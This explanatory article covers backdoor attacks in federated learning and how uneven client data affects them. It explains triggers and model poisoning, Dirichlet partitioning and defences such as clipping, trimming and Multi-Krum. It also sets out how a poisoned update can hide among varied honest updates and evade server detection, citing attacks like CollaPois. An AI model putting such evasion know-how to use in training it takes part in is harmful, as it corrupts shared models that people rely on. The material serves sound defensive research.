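# Non-identically distributed client data and backdoor attacks in federated learning

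## Federated learning, backdoors and clients with different data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations who hold it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it with phones in mind. What people type and photograph is useful for training a keyboard or photo app, but much of it is too private to copy into a data centre, so the phones train the model and send back only their changes. Hospitals can use the same method to train a joint research model, and banks can use it to train a joint fraud detector. The participants are called clients, and a central server coordinates them.

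In a backdoor attack, someone who controls one or a few clients trains the shared model to misbehave on inputs they choose while it works normally on everything else. They can do this because the server never sees the clients' data. Whether such attacks work better when clients hold different kinds of data depends on what "work better" means. Researchers often say they do, because honest contributions then vary so much that a poisoned one no longer stands out.

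### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. In round t, the server sends the current model's parameters, a list of numbers written wₜ, to a random subset of the clients. Each selected client k trains the model on its own examples, adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors on them. It then sends back the client update Δₖ, which is the new parameters minus wₜ. The server averages the updates and adds the average to wₜ to get the model for the next round.

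The basic averaging rule is FedAvg, short for Federated Averaging. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, write it in terms of updates:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + η · (Σₖ nₖ Δₖ) / (Σₖ nₖ)

The sums run over the clients selected in that round, nₖ is the number of examples client k holds, and η is the server's learning rate, which sets how far the model moves. With η = 1 the new model is simply the weighted average of the clients' models. There is also an unweighted version, in which each of the m selected clients counts the same:

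wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (η / m) · Σₖ Δₖ

The choice matters because each client reports its own nₖ. Suppose nine clients hold 100 examples each and a tenth claims to hold 900. The weighted rule gives the tenth client 50% of the weight in the average, compared with 10% under the unweighted rule. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) use the unweighted rule for this reason in *BackFed*, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, and note that earlier attack papers differ in which rule they use.

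### What a backdoor is

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, gives an example of a backdoor attack. An attacker adds a small visual artefact to some training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird". A model trained on these pictures learns to associate the artefact with birds. Anybody who then adds the same artefact to a picture of a green car can make the model classify the car as a bird. The artefact is the trigger, "bird" is the target class, and the hidden behaviour is the backdoor.

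Two numbers describe how well this has gone. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. If f is the model, y the true class of an input x and y\* the target class, then

ASR = Pr[ f(x with trigger) = y\* | y ≠ y\* ]

*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of backdoor attacks by several cooperating clients, defines the attack success rate this way. The condition y ≠ y\* excludes images that already belong to the attacker's target class. If that class is "bird", a model that labels a picture of a bird with the trigger as "bird" is correct, so the result shouldn't count as a success for the attacker. In a test set with ten equally common classes, including the bird pictures would give a 10% attack success rate even for a perfect model that had never been trained on the trigger.

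The other number is main-task accuracy, the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs without a trigger. The attacker wants this to stay high, because ruining the model would expose the attack. A backdoored model that still tells cars from birds passes every test that doesn't include the trigger.

### What the attacker controls

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) first demonstrated the backdoor attack, using an image classifier and a next-word predictor trained on Reddit posts. It showed that a single client, selected in a single round, could replace the shared model with a backdoored one that performed its ordinary task just as well.

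The threat model for backdoor attacks in federated learning (what the attacker can and can't do) has become more or less standard. The attacker fully controls one or several clients, for instance phones with malware on them. This includes their local data, their training procedure, and their updates until they are sent, and the attacker may change tactics from round to round. The attacker can't control the aggregation rule or the honest clients. Dao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows neither the other clients nor the server's aggregation rule, a stricter assumption than in some papers.

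A malicious client can attack in two ways. In data poisoning, it alters its training examples or their labels and then trains as agreed. In model poisoning, it interferes with the training procedure or edits its update directly. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, as *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out, because every data-poisoning attack results in an altered update. Researchers have not settled how much of what model poisoning can do is also possible through data poisoning alone.

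Averaging dilutes any single contribution, so an attacker who can edit the update has a reason to enlarge it, but its unusual length then makes it easier to detect. An update from data poisoning may be about as long as other clients' updates and differ from them mostly in direction. Honest clients' updates also differ in direction when their data differ, which can make the poisoned update harder to identify.

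### Why clients' data differ

Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example is a separate draw from one common source. In federated learning, IID means that each client's dataset looks like a random sample from all clients' pooled data. The loss that client k minimises, Fₖ(w), then equals the overall loss f(w) on average, and all clients' updates move the model in roughly the same direction. With non-IID data this no longer holds, and McMahan and colleagues write that Fₖ "could be an arbitrarily bad approximation to f".

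Data can fail to be IID in several ways. The most studied is label skew, where clients hold the classes in different proportions. Vicente et al. (2025), in *Modular Federated Learning*, give the example of two identical security cameras watching gardens in different countries. If cacti don't grow in one country, the camera there never collects an example of the class "cactus". The same label can also have different features on different clients. Two people write the same word with different slant and stroke width, and a parked car looks different in a snowy region. Clients can also hold different amounts of data, since some people use an app far more than others. Finally, clients may attach different labels to the same input, as when two readers disagree about whether a sentence is positive. No single model can then be right for every client, even without an attack.

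Such differences are common because each client usually corresponds to a particular person, place or stretch of time. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, the IID assumption "almost never holds in practice". Handwriting data shows several of these differences at once. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) points to both the distinct handwriting styles and the widely varying amounts of data per writer in FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters with one client per writer.

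Few public datasets come already divided among real clients, as Jimenez, Solans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Non-IID data in Federated Learning*. Researchers therefore usually split an ordinary dataset among simulated clients, often by drawing class shares from a Dirichlet distribution. This produces mostly label skew, so most of the evidence about uneven data and backdoors concerns label skew and may not carry over to clients whose data differ in other ways, such as handwriting.

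### What the server can do about it

The simplest server runs FedAvg with no defence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule based on a linear combination of the clients' vectors, including plain averaging, can tolerate even one client that is free to send anything. Whatever the other clients send, there is a vector the attacker could send that would move the sum to a point of its choice.

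Norm clipping limits the damage a malicious client can do by capping the length of each update. The server picks a maximum M and divides each update Δₖ by max(1, ‖Δₖ‖/M), where ‖Δₖ‖ is the update's length. If M is 3, an update of length 6 shrinks by half and keeps its direction, while one of length 2 is unchanged. The server applies this cap to every client without trying to identify the malicious ones.

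In coordinate-wise trimming, the server sorts the clients' values for each parameter, discards a fixed fraction at each end, and averages the rest. With ten clients and a fraction of one tenth, it drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other eight. The coordinate-wise median keeps only the middle. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, proved strong guarantees for both rules, but they assumed that all machines draw their data from the same distribution. That assumption fails when clients' data distributions differ, even if there is no attacker.

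Similarity-based defences compare whole updates with one another. The best known is Multi-Krum. If the server receives n updates and assumes that up to f are malicious, it scores each update by its average squared distance to its n − f nearest updates (counting itself). It then averages the m updates with the lowest scores, which are those closest to many others. Krum is the version that keeps only one update. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, in the sense that its error stays within a fixed multiple of the honest updates' spread, so the guarantee is weaker when that spread is large.

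Other rules in this family sort the updates into clusters and treat some clusters as suspect. The defence in *FedSurrogate* (2026) clusters clients on a few critical layers of the network, then replaces a flagged client's versions of those layers with those of its nearest trusted neighbour instead of expelling the client. Some defences treat similarity between clients as a sign of attack rather than honesty, on the theory that several malicious clients with a shared goal will resemble each other more than honest clients do.

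All of these comparisons require the server to read individual updates. Secure aggregation prevents this by using a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server. Bagdasaryan and colleagues emphasised this conflict. Studies of defences generally assume that the server can read every update.

### Two questions inside one claim

Jimenez and colleagues list susceptibility to attack among the effects of non-IID data, which they say can aggravate poisoning. This could mean that the shared model learns the backdoor more readily when clients' data differ, which could happen even if the server only averages the updates. Or it could mean that poisoned updates are harder to distinguish from honest ones, which matters only if the server tries to detect them.

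*Curse or Redemption?* (Zawad, Ali and colleagues, 2021) found that making client data more uneven made backdoor attacks less effective and less predictable, but also harder to detect. It explains that a client with skewed data overfits to the features it sees most, and these strong local features can drown out the trigger. The same overfitting makes honest clients look like compromised ones, so defences that search for unusually skewed updates become less effective. *FedLSG* (2026), a study of federated models for graph data, also reports that IID clients were more vulnerable than non-IID clients, and suggests that a poisoned update can more easily influence clean clients whose data is similar.

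Label skew could also help a backdoor persist. Sun and colleagues observe that honest clients who hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack can repair the model as training goes on. Under label skew, fewer clients hold those examples, and in many rounds the server may select none of these clients. Experiments are needed to determine whether this outweighs the opposing effect, and the answer could well vary with the trigger and the task.

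There is less dispute about whether uneven data helps or hinders detection. Differences among honest clients change both the length and the direction of their updates, and *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) argues that many existing defences can't distinguish deviations caused by uneven data from those caused by an attack. This can let attacks through, but it can also make a defence reject honest updates. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) tested a defence called FedMAST on three degrees of unevenness. The defence contained the attack each time, but it wrongly rejected between 24% and 29% of honest updates. These errors were concentrated on a few clients with unusual data, and in the five worst-hit partitions the rate was 82% to 93%.

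False alarms can also help an attacker whose update goes undetected. If one of ten updates is malicious and the server wrongly discards three honest ones, the malicious share of an unweighted average rises from a tenth to a seventh. A high ASR on uneven data with a defence switched on could therefore mean that the backdoor was easier to learn, that the defence missed malicious updates, or that it discarded honest ones. Telling these apart requires at least a second run on the same partition with the defence switched off, and a record of which updates the server rejected.

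## How Dirichlet partitioning creates clients with different data

Researchers often simulate uneven clients with CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images split equally among ten classes, such as trucks, cats and birds. When they divide these images by Dirichlet sampling, the concentration parameter α sets how uneven the result is. There are two ways to do this, and papers use α differently, so with α = 0.5 the average client can end up with the equivalent of about 1.4 classes or about 4.

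### The Dirichlet distribution

A Dirichlet distribution produces random lists of proportions that add up to 1. It has one positive parameter for each class, a₁, a₂ and so on, and the density of a list of proportions q₁, q₂, … is

f(q) = (1/B) · q₁^(a₁−1) · q₂^(a₂−1) · …

with one factor for each class and a constant B that makes the total probability 1. If every parameter equals 1, all lists are equally likely. If the parameters are below 1, the exponents are negative, so the density rises as a proportion approaches zero, and a typical draw gives nearly everything to a few classes. With parameters well above 1, most draws lie close to the average.

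If the parameters sum to A, then qᵢ has mean mᵢ = aᵢ/A and variance mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(A + 1). The ratios between the parameters therefore determine the average proportions, and a larger sum tends to keep each draw closer to them. Multiplying every parameter by ten, for example, makes the clients more alike without changing the means.

### Drawing each client's class proportions

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a separate class mix for each client from the Dirichlet distribution Dir(αp). Here p lists the class proportions in the whole population, which they set to 0.1 for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

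1. Choose α, the number of clients and the number of images per client. Hsu and colleagues used 100 clients with 500 images each.
2. For each client, draw class proportions q from Dir(αp). With ten equal classes, each class has the parameter α/10.
3. Multiply q by 500 and round to whole images.
4. Take that many images of each class from the dataset and give them to the client.

Each client's class mix approaches p as α grows and narrows to a single randomly chosen class as α approaches zero. All clients have the same amount of data whatever α is, so this procedure isolates label skew from differences in size.

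### Drawing each class's shares across clients

A few months earlier, *Bayesian Nonparametric Federated Learning of Neural Networks* (Yurochkin, Agarwal et al., 2019) had instead used a Dirichlet distribution to divide each class among the clients.

1. For one class, draw a list of shares, one per client, from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution in which every client has the parameter α. Yurochkin and colleagues used α = 0.5.
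2. Multiply the shares by the number of images in the class and round to whole images.
3. Shuffle the images of that class and deal them out in those amounts.
4. Repeat with a fresh draw for every other class.

A client's dataset consists of all the images it receives across the classes. Each image goes to exactly one client, but the datasets can differ in size, and some contain no images from certain classes. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021), an experimental comparison of federated learning methods, and *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) both use this per-class procedure.

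### An example with three clients

Suppose the per-class procedure divides a dataset of 100 cars, 100 birds and 100 cats among three clients. The draw for cars gives the clients shares of 0.726, 0.031 and 0.243. The draw for birds gives 0.085, 0.904 and 0.011, and the draw for cats gives 0.402, 0.155 and 0.443.

These shares don't correspond to whole images. Rounding each one separately can create or lose an image, so it is safer to round the running totals. For cars the running totals are 72.6, 75.7 and 100, which round down to 72, 75 and 100. The clients therefore get 72, 3 and 25 cars, and the total is right by construction. The same method for the other classes gives this partition:

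| | Client A | Client B | Client C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 72 | 3 | 25 | 100 |
| Birds | 8 | 90 | 2 | 100 |
| Cats | 40 | 15 | 45 | 100 |
| All images | 120 | 108 | 72 | 300 |

Client B holds mostly birds, and client A has two thirds more data than client C. If the server weights each update by the client's number of examples, A's update also gets two thirds more weight than C's.

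The per-client procedure has a different problem on the same dataset, because the clients' draws can require more images of a class than exist. Suppose each client should hold 100 images, and the draws assign 80 cars, 5 birds and 15 cats to A; 60, 30 and 10 to B; and 2, 90 and 8 to C. Together they require 142 cars, but the dataset has only 100. If A's images are allocated first, then B's, only 20 cars are left for B and none for C. Once the available images have been allocated according to the draws, B and C are short 67 images in total, and the only images left are 67 cats. Filling the gaps with these cats gives B 20% cars and 50% cats, instead of the 60% cars and 10% cats in its draw.

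### Why the same α can mean different partitions

The sum of the squares of a client's class proportions is a simple measure of how concentrated its data is. This sum is the chance that two images picked at random from the client (with replacement) belong to the same class. A client with k equally common classes has a sum of k · (1/k)² = 1/k, so one divided by the sum gives an effective number of classes.

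The expected square of a proportion is its squared mean plus its variance:

E[qᵢ²] = mᵢ² + mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/(A + 1)

With ten equally common classes, every mᵢ is 0.1. If α = 0.5, each class has the parameter 0.05 in Dir(αp), and the parameters add up to A = 0.5. The expected square of each class's share of a client's data is 0.01 + 0.09/1.5 = 0.07, and the sum over the ten classes is 0.70. This gives 1/0.70, or about 1.4, effective classes per client.

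Now draw the client's class mix from a symmetric Dir(0.5), in which each class has the parameter 0.5. The parameters add up to A = 5, the expected square is 0.01 + 0.09/6 = 0.025, and the sum is 0.25. That is 4 effective classes. (Both figures are one divided by the average sum, which is slightly different from the average of each client's own effective number.)

For N equally common classes, each with parameter a, the expected sum simplifies to (1 + a)/(1 + Na). A symmetric Dir(α) over N classes is the same distribution as Dir(αp) with α multiplied by N, so with ten classes a symmetric 0.5 corresponds to 5 in the notation of Hsu and colleagues. The two forms differ more as the number of classes grows. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, α = 0.5 still gives about 1.5 effective classes in Dir(αp), but 34 in the symmetric form.

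The difference is large enough to affect a backdoor experiment, because honest clients can correct the model's errors on a class only if they hold examples of it. If each label on a 500-image client is drawn independently from that client's class mix, the probability that the client has no images of a given class is the product of (A − a + i)/(A + i) for i from 0 to 499. With ten classes and α = 0.5, this probability is 66% in Dir(αp) and 9% in the symmetric form. The table gives both probabilities for other values of α with the same settings.

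| α | Effective classes, Dir(αp) | Effective classes, symmetric Dir(α) | Clients without a given class, Dir(αp) | Clients without a given class, symmetric Dir(α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 84% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 66% | 9% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 50% | 2% |
| 10 | 5.5 | 9.2 | 2% | about 0% |

The per-class procedure of Yurochkin and colleagues behaves much like the symmetric form when there are many clients. A symmetric Dirichlet draw is a set of independent gamma-distributed random numbers with shape α, each divided by their total. For one class, that total runs over all the clients. With many clients it hardly varies from class to class, so dividing by it rescales every class by about the same amount. A client's shares of the ten classes are therefore roughly proportional to ten independent gamma numbers, and dividing the shares by their sum gives a class mix from roughly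 a symmetric Dir(α).

The client's size is proportional to that same sum. Ten gamma numbers with shape 0.5 add up to a gamma number with shape 5, whose mean and variance are both 5. The coefficient of variation, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean, is therefore √5/5, or about 0.45. If clients hold 500 images on average, the standard deviation is about 220 images. With only ten clients, the exact coefficient is 0.39, and with α = 0.1 and many clients, it rises to about 1. Lowering α in the per-class procedure therefore changes both the mix of classes each client holds and how much client sizes vary, and either could explain a change in attack success rate.

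### How papers describe the procedure

Citations don't reliably show which version a paper used. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) draws each client's class mix from a symmetric Dirichlet with α = 0.5 and cites Yurochkin and colleagues, among others, for the practice. *Overcoming label shift with target-aware federated learning* (2024) also credits Yurochkin and colleagues with this per-client version, although they describe splitting each class across clients. *FedAgain* (2026), a study of kidney stone identification, splits each class across clients, also with α = 0.5, but cites Hsu and colleagues, who describe the per-client version.

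Some descriptions of the partition are inconsistent. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) defines its proportions as each client's share of each class, which is the per-class procedure. But it draws them from a ten-dimensional Dirichlet distribution, which matches its ten classes rather than its 16 clients. It also describes the number of examples per client as imbalanced, but later assigns exactly 3,125 images to every client. A reader would need the code to reproduce this partition.

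Rules of thumb for α have the same problem. According to the survey *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), values from 0.1 to 0.5 generally produce highly skewed clients. With ten classes, this range corresponds to 1.1 to 1.4 effective classes per client in Dir(αp), and 1.8 to 4 in the symmetric form. I would call 1.1 to 1.4 extreme skew and 4 fairly moderate.

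*DP-Hype* (2025), which uses the per-class procedure, treats α = 30 as closer to IID than non-IID. That fits the formula, which gives 9.7 effective classes out of ten for a symmetric Dirichlet with this α. The same α in Dir(αp) would give only 7.8.

### Classes that run out, tiny clients and random seeds

Shortages like that of cars in the three-client example also occur at full scale. One hundred clients with 500 images each use up the whole CIFAR-10 training set, so to avoid a shortage, the clients' combined demand for each class would have to be exactly 5,000 images. At α = 0.5 in Dir(αp), each client's proportion of a class has a variance of 0.06. The combined demand for a class has a standard deviation of 500 · √(100 · 0.06), or about 1,225 images, so classes are often oversubscribed by a fifth or more.

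If the researcher draws images without replacement, a class runs out when the clients' shares of it add up to more images than it has. The last clients then get images from whatever classes are left, so their data no longer follows the class mix drawn for them. Sampling with replacement would avoid this, but different clients could then hold copies of the same image, which would make their updates more alike.

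Another solution is to adjust the client sizes. *FedCor* (2021) draws each client's class mix from Dir(αp), then solves for client sizes that use up every class exactly. If several sets of sizes work, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squares, so that the data isn't concentrated on a few clients. *FedCompass* (Li, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2023) uses one Dirichlet draw for client sizes and another for class mixes, then rescales each class to match the number of images available. This uses every image but shifts the class mixes somewhat.

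The per-class procedure cannot run out of a class, but it can leave a client with almost no data. *Federated Learning with Projected Trajectory Regularization* (2023) used α values of 0.01 and 0.04 and found that, with 40 clients on CIFAR-10, some could easily receive no data. For ten clients at α = 0.01, it lists surprisingly even sizes, from 2,936 to 9,419 images. The plain procedure would on average leave about two of the ten clients with less than 1% of every class, so the code may have included a balancing step that the paper doesn't describe.

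A researcher can also set a minimum size for each client's dataset and redraw the whole partition until every client reaches it. This favours more even partitions, especially at small α, where most draws fail to meet the minimum. Partitions in two papers can therefore differ even with the same α and procedure, if one paper used a minimum of ten images per client and the other used none.

Even with identical code, the random seed affects how many clients hold a given class. With ten clients of 500 images each and α = 0.5 in Dir(αp), an average of 3.4 clients hold any images of a given class, ignoring shortages of images in any class. But for about one seed in ten, at most one client holds the class, and for about one in twelve, six or more do. An attack on that class can therefore be tested under very different conditions depending on the seed.

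Averaging over several partitions reduces this problem. Hsu and colleagues averaged their results over five populations for each α, and Yurochkin and colleagues ran ten trials of each setting. *FedGPS* (2025) holds α at 0.1 and varies the seed to test its method on several partitions. *GCA* (2026) uses the same partition for every method at a given seed, so that the methods can be compared. A backdoor study needs several partitions and needs to test every defence on the same ones, because otherwise a defence may look better only because its partition was easier.

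### Other ways to create label skew

The oldest alternative to Dirichlet partitioning limits how many classes each client holds. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, by label, cut it into shards and gave each client two of them. Later versions directly assign each client a fixed number of classes. A client with two equally common classes has 2 effective classes and no examples of the other eight. Hsu and colleagues considered such splits somewhat unrealistic, partly because real clients' data follows more complex distributions. *Convergence Analysis of Sequential Federated Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2023) combines a cap on the number of classes with Dirichlet sampling. Its method first sets which classes each client may hold, then divides each class among the clients allowed to have it, using shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.

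Papers on attacks and defences often use group assignment instead. *FLTrust* (2020), which proposes a defence, splits the clients into as many groups as there are classes. An image with label l goes to group l with probability q and otherwise to one of the other groups at random. The clients within a group share its images evenly. With ten classes, q = 0.1 makes the clients' data IID. At q = 0.5, half of the images of the digit 5 go to group 5, and each other group gets about 5.6% of them.

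Under group assignment, a client's sum of squared proportions is then 0.5² + 9 · 0.056², or about 0.28, which gives 3.6 effective classes. This is close to the 4 of a symmetric Dir(0.5), but the two methods give clients quite different data. With group assignment, a client with 500 images has about 28 of each less common class, so practically no client lacks a class, whereas in the Dirichlet partition any given class is missing from 9% of clients.

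*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) shows that partitions can be hard to rank. In its standard setting, 80% of a client's data can belong to one class, or about 1.6 effective classes. It also tests what it calls a more extreme case, in which each client has data from only about three classes. If those three are equally common, the client has 3 effective classes, so its data is less concentrated than in the standard setting. The case is more extreme in that the client has no examples of the remaining classes.

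Two-level sampling makes related classes appear together. *Adaptive Federated Optimization* (2020) applied it to CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader categories. For example, "seal" is one of five classes of aquatic mammals. Each client first draws a mix of broad categories from one Dirichlet distribution, then a mix of classes within each category from another. A client with many seals is therefore more likely to have other aquatic mammals, as a person who photographs the sea would. *Fed-BAC* (2026) instead uses two levels for a system with several servers. It draws class proportions for the servers and then for the clients under each server, so data can differ sharply between regions.

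### What label skew leaves out

All of these methods shuffle the images within each class before dividing them among clients. One client may have far more cat images than another, but its cat images are a random sample of all the cat images in the dataset. The distribution of labels, P(y), therefore differs between clients, while the distribution of images given their label, P(x | y), is the same for all clients.

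Real clients usually differ in their mix of classes, their inputs, and how much data they hold. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) uses the term "feature skew" for differences in the inputs and "quantity skew" for differences in the amount of data. Researchers can simulate quantity skew by drawing client sizes from a Dirichlet distribution while keeping the class mix constant. Feature skew is harder to simulate realistically. One method divides the images evenly and adds a different amount of noise to each client's images, but this is a poor imitation of natural differences such as those between two people's handwriting.

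A backdoor attack changes an image's appearance as well as its label. If honest clients differ only in their class proportions, an update trained on an unusual visual pattern may stand out more than it would among clients with different cameras or handwriting. Dirichlet partitioning doesn't create such visual differences, however small α is, so experiments that rely on it can't test whether those differences make backdoors harder to detect.

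### Measuring the partition itself

Because α describes only the random draw, a paper should also measure the resulting partition. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2020) does this with an average earth mover's distance. For each client, it sums the absolute differences between the client's class proportions and those of the whole population, then averages these sums across clients, weighted by client size. The result lies between 0, when every client has the same class proportions, and 2.

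In the three-client example, cars, birds and cats each make up a third of the dataset, so client A's 120 images would include 40 of each if they matched it. A has 72 cars, 8 birds and 40 cats, a total difference of 64 images. The total differences for B and C are 108 and 44. Dividing the sum, 216, by 300 images gives an average distance of 0.72.

The two meanings of α also give different values on this measure. With ten classes, α = 0.1 gives an expected distance of about 1.74 in Dir(αp) and 1.42 in the symmetric form. Hsu and colleagues found that the accuracy of federated training dropped substantially at distances of about 1.7 to 2.0, even without an attack. Two backdoor experiments with α = 0.1 could therefore differ in whether the data split alone substantially reduces accuracy.

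The Jensen-Shannon distance is another common choice. It compares a client's proportions q and the population's proportions p with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(q, p) = √( ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) )

The two sums are Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how poorly one distribution approximates another. The divergence of the population from a client is infinite if the client lacks a class, which is common under label skew. Comparing both distributions with their midpoint avoids this, and the distance always lies between 0 and 1. For the three clients it is 0.31, 0.47 and 0.38, so B is again the most unusual.

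Both distances depend on the number of classes and the size of the clients. With ten equally common classes, even a client with a single class has an earth mover's distance of only 1.8. With many classes and small clients, chance alone produces high values. One dataset in the 2020 paper, photographs of plants and animals divided by the people who took them, has a distance of 1.83. It covers 1,203 species, and its 9,275 clients have 13 images each on average. A random sample of 13 images would have a distance of about 1.98 because it can include at most 13 species. It is therefore useful to compare a dataset's distance with the distance after shuffling all the images among clients of the same sizes.

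An average can also fail to show the clients that matter most in a backdoor experiment. It helps to report the range of client sizes and how many honest clients hold the target class and the classes that the attacker wants the model to misclassify, along with α, the exact form of the Dirichlet distribution and the seeds. It also helps to describe the malicious clients' data, because the amount they hold determines their influence when the server weights updates by the number of examples.

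## Theory: why differences among honest clients can hide a poisoned update

Uneven client data may help a backdoor attack through averaging as well as by making detection harder. When the server averages updates, the honest ones partly cancel each other, so a malicious update has more influence even if the server has no defence. The arithmetic behind both arguments is simple, but each relies on an assumption that may fail when clients' data differ.

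### Detecting a poisoned update

Suppose a server scores every update and rejects those that score too high. Honest scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and poisoned scores follow the same curve shifted up by 4. If the server sets its cut-off two standard deviations above the honest mean, it catches 98% of poisoned updates and wrongly rejects about 2% of honest ones.

Suppose the clients' data become more uneven and both standard deviations grow to 3. The same rule puts the cut-off at 6, which is above the average poisoned score, so the server catches only 25% of poisoned updates. It could keep the cut-off at 2 and catch 75%, but it would also reject 25% of honest updates. If one update in ten is poisoned, about three quarters of the rejected updates would be honest.

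Detection depends on the ratio of the shift to the spread, which falls here from 4 to 1.33. The argument therefore assumes that the shift doesn't grow with the spread. If the poisoned scores rose to 12, the server would catch as many as before. The shift can also be smaller than expected or go in the opposite direction. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a detection method, describes a case with very uneven client data in which a malicious client's gradients were slightly shorter than those of most honest clients. A server looking for unusually long updates would have missed it.

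A server can also choose a different score for judging updates. *FedGrad* (2023) tested its filter on CIFAR-10 with group assignment, at levels of label skew from none (IID) to extreme, and the filter detected every malicious client at every level. The test covered one kind of attack, but it shows that an update hidden on one score may be visible on another.

Averaging several scores can also help. If nine independent scores each have a shift of 4 and a spread of 3, their average has a shift of 4 and a spread of 1, as in the original example. But scores computed from the same update are rarely independent, since a client with mostly bird pictures may look unusual on all of them. Averaging one client's scores over nine rounds reduces the randomness of individual rounds, but it has the same weakness because the client still has mostly bird pictures in every round.

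### Averaging updates that point in different directions

Take n honest updates of length 1, and let c be the average cosine between pairs of them. The cosine is 1 for two updates that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The average of the updates has length

‖average‖ = √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) · c)

Suppose nine honest updates each have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity c. Their average has length 0.75 when c = 0.5, but only 0.39 when c = 0.05. Relative to the honest average, a malicious update of length 1 is therefore 1.9 times as large in the second case as in the first.

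The malicious update doesn't move the model any further, though. In an unweighted average of ten updates, it contributes 0.1 in both cases, while the honest clients' contribution falls from 0.67 to 0.35. This fall helps the backdoor only if the honest movement would have worked against it. If honest updates are at right angles to the change that creates the backdoor, their cancellation slows learning of the main task but has no direct effect on the backdoor. Honest updates may also get longer as clients' data become more skewed. If they were 1.9 times as long, the gain would disappear.

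Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, designed an attack called CollaPois around the averaging argument. They point out that uneven data helps ordinary data poisoning less, because the malicious clients also train on differing data and so their updates scatter too. In CollaPois, all malicious clients instead pull the shared model towards one backdoored model that the attacker trained in advance.

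An example with nine honest and three malicious clients, each sending an update of length 1, shows how much this matters. The table gives the length of the average malicious update divided by the length of the average honest update.

| Malicious updates | Honest cosine 0.5 | Honest cosine 0.05 | Gain from uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| As varied as the honest ones | 1.10 | 1.54 | 1.4 times |
| All in the same direction | 1.34 | 2.54 | 1.9 times |

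With as many malicious clients as honest ones, and equally varied updates, there would be no gain at all.

Even a lone attacker can lose the advantage. Part of its update comes from its own ordinary data and part from the backdoor. Suppose these parts are at right angles and the whole update has a fixed length of 1. If the ordinary part has length 0.6, the backdoor part has length 0.8. If more skewed data increases the ordinary part to 0.9, the backdoor part shrinks to 0.44, about 0.54 times its former length, which almost exactly cancels the 1.9-fold gain.

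### Why a server can't always tell rare data from an attack

An honest client with unusual data can send exactly the same update as an attacker. For example, if only one client has pictures of cacti, its update may change parts of the model that no other client's update changes. If the server rejects that update, the model may never learn to recognise a cactus.

This problem is central to Byzantine-robust learning, the study of training with participants who may send anything. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved that the problem limits every algorithm. Their proof compares two situations that look identical to the server but have different correct answers.

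For example, ten clients train a model with one parameter, x. Nine have the loss x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The tenth behaves as if its loss were (x − 10)²/2, which is lowest at x = 10. If the tenth client is honest, the average loss of all ten is lowest at x = 1. If it is malicious, only the other nine count, and the correct answer is x = 0. The server receives the same information in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The choice with the smallest worst-case error is x = 0.5, which is off by 0.5 in either case and leaves the honest clients' average loss 0.125 above its minimum.

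In general, let δ be the share of clients that may be malicious, ζ² a limit on the variance of the honest clients' gradients, and μ the curvature of the losses. (A gradient shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and an honest client moves against it.) In at least one of the two situations, the excess loss is at least

δζ² / (8μ)

In the example, δ = 0.1, ζ² = 10 and μ = 1, which again gives 0.125. The published proof has a 4 instead of the 8 because it omits a factor of one half from the loss, but the theorem still holds because it is stated only up to a constant. More rounds of training wouldn't reduce this error, because the server still couldn't determine which situation it was in.

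Rules that favour typical updates can do badly even without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model with 20 honest clients on a version of MNIST in which some classes were much rarer than others. When the clients' data went from IID to non-IID, Krum's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median's from 97.7% to 80.4%. Plain averaging stayed at about 98.8%.

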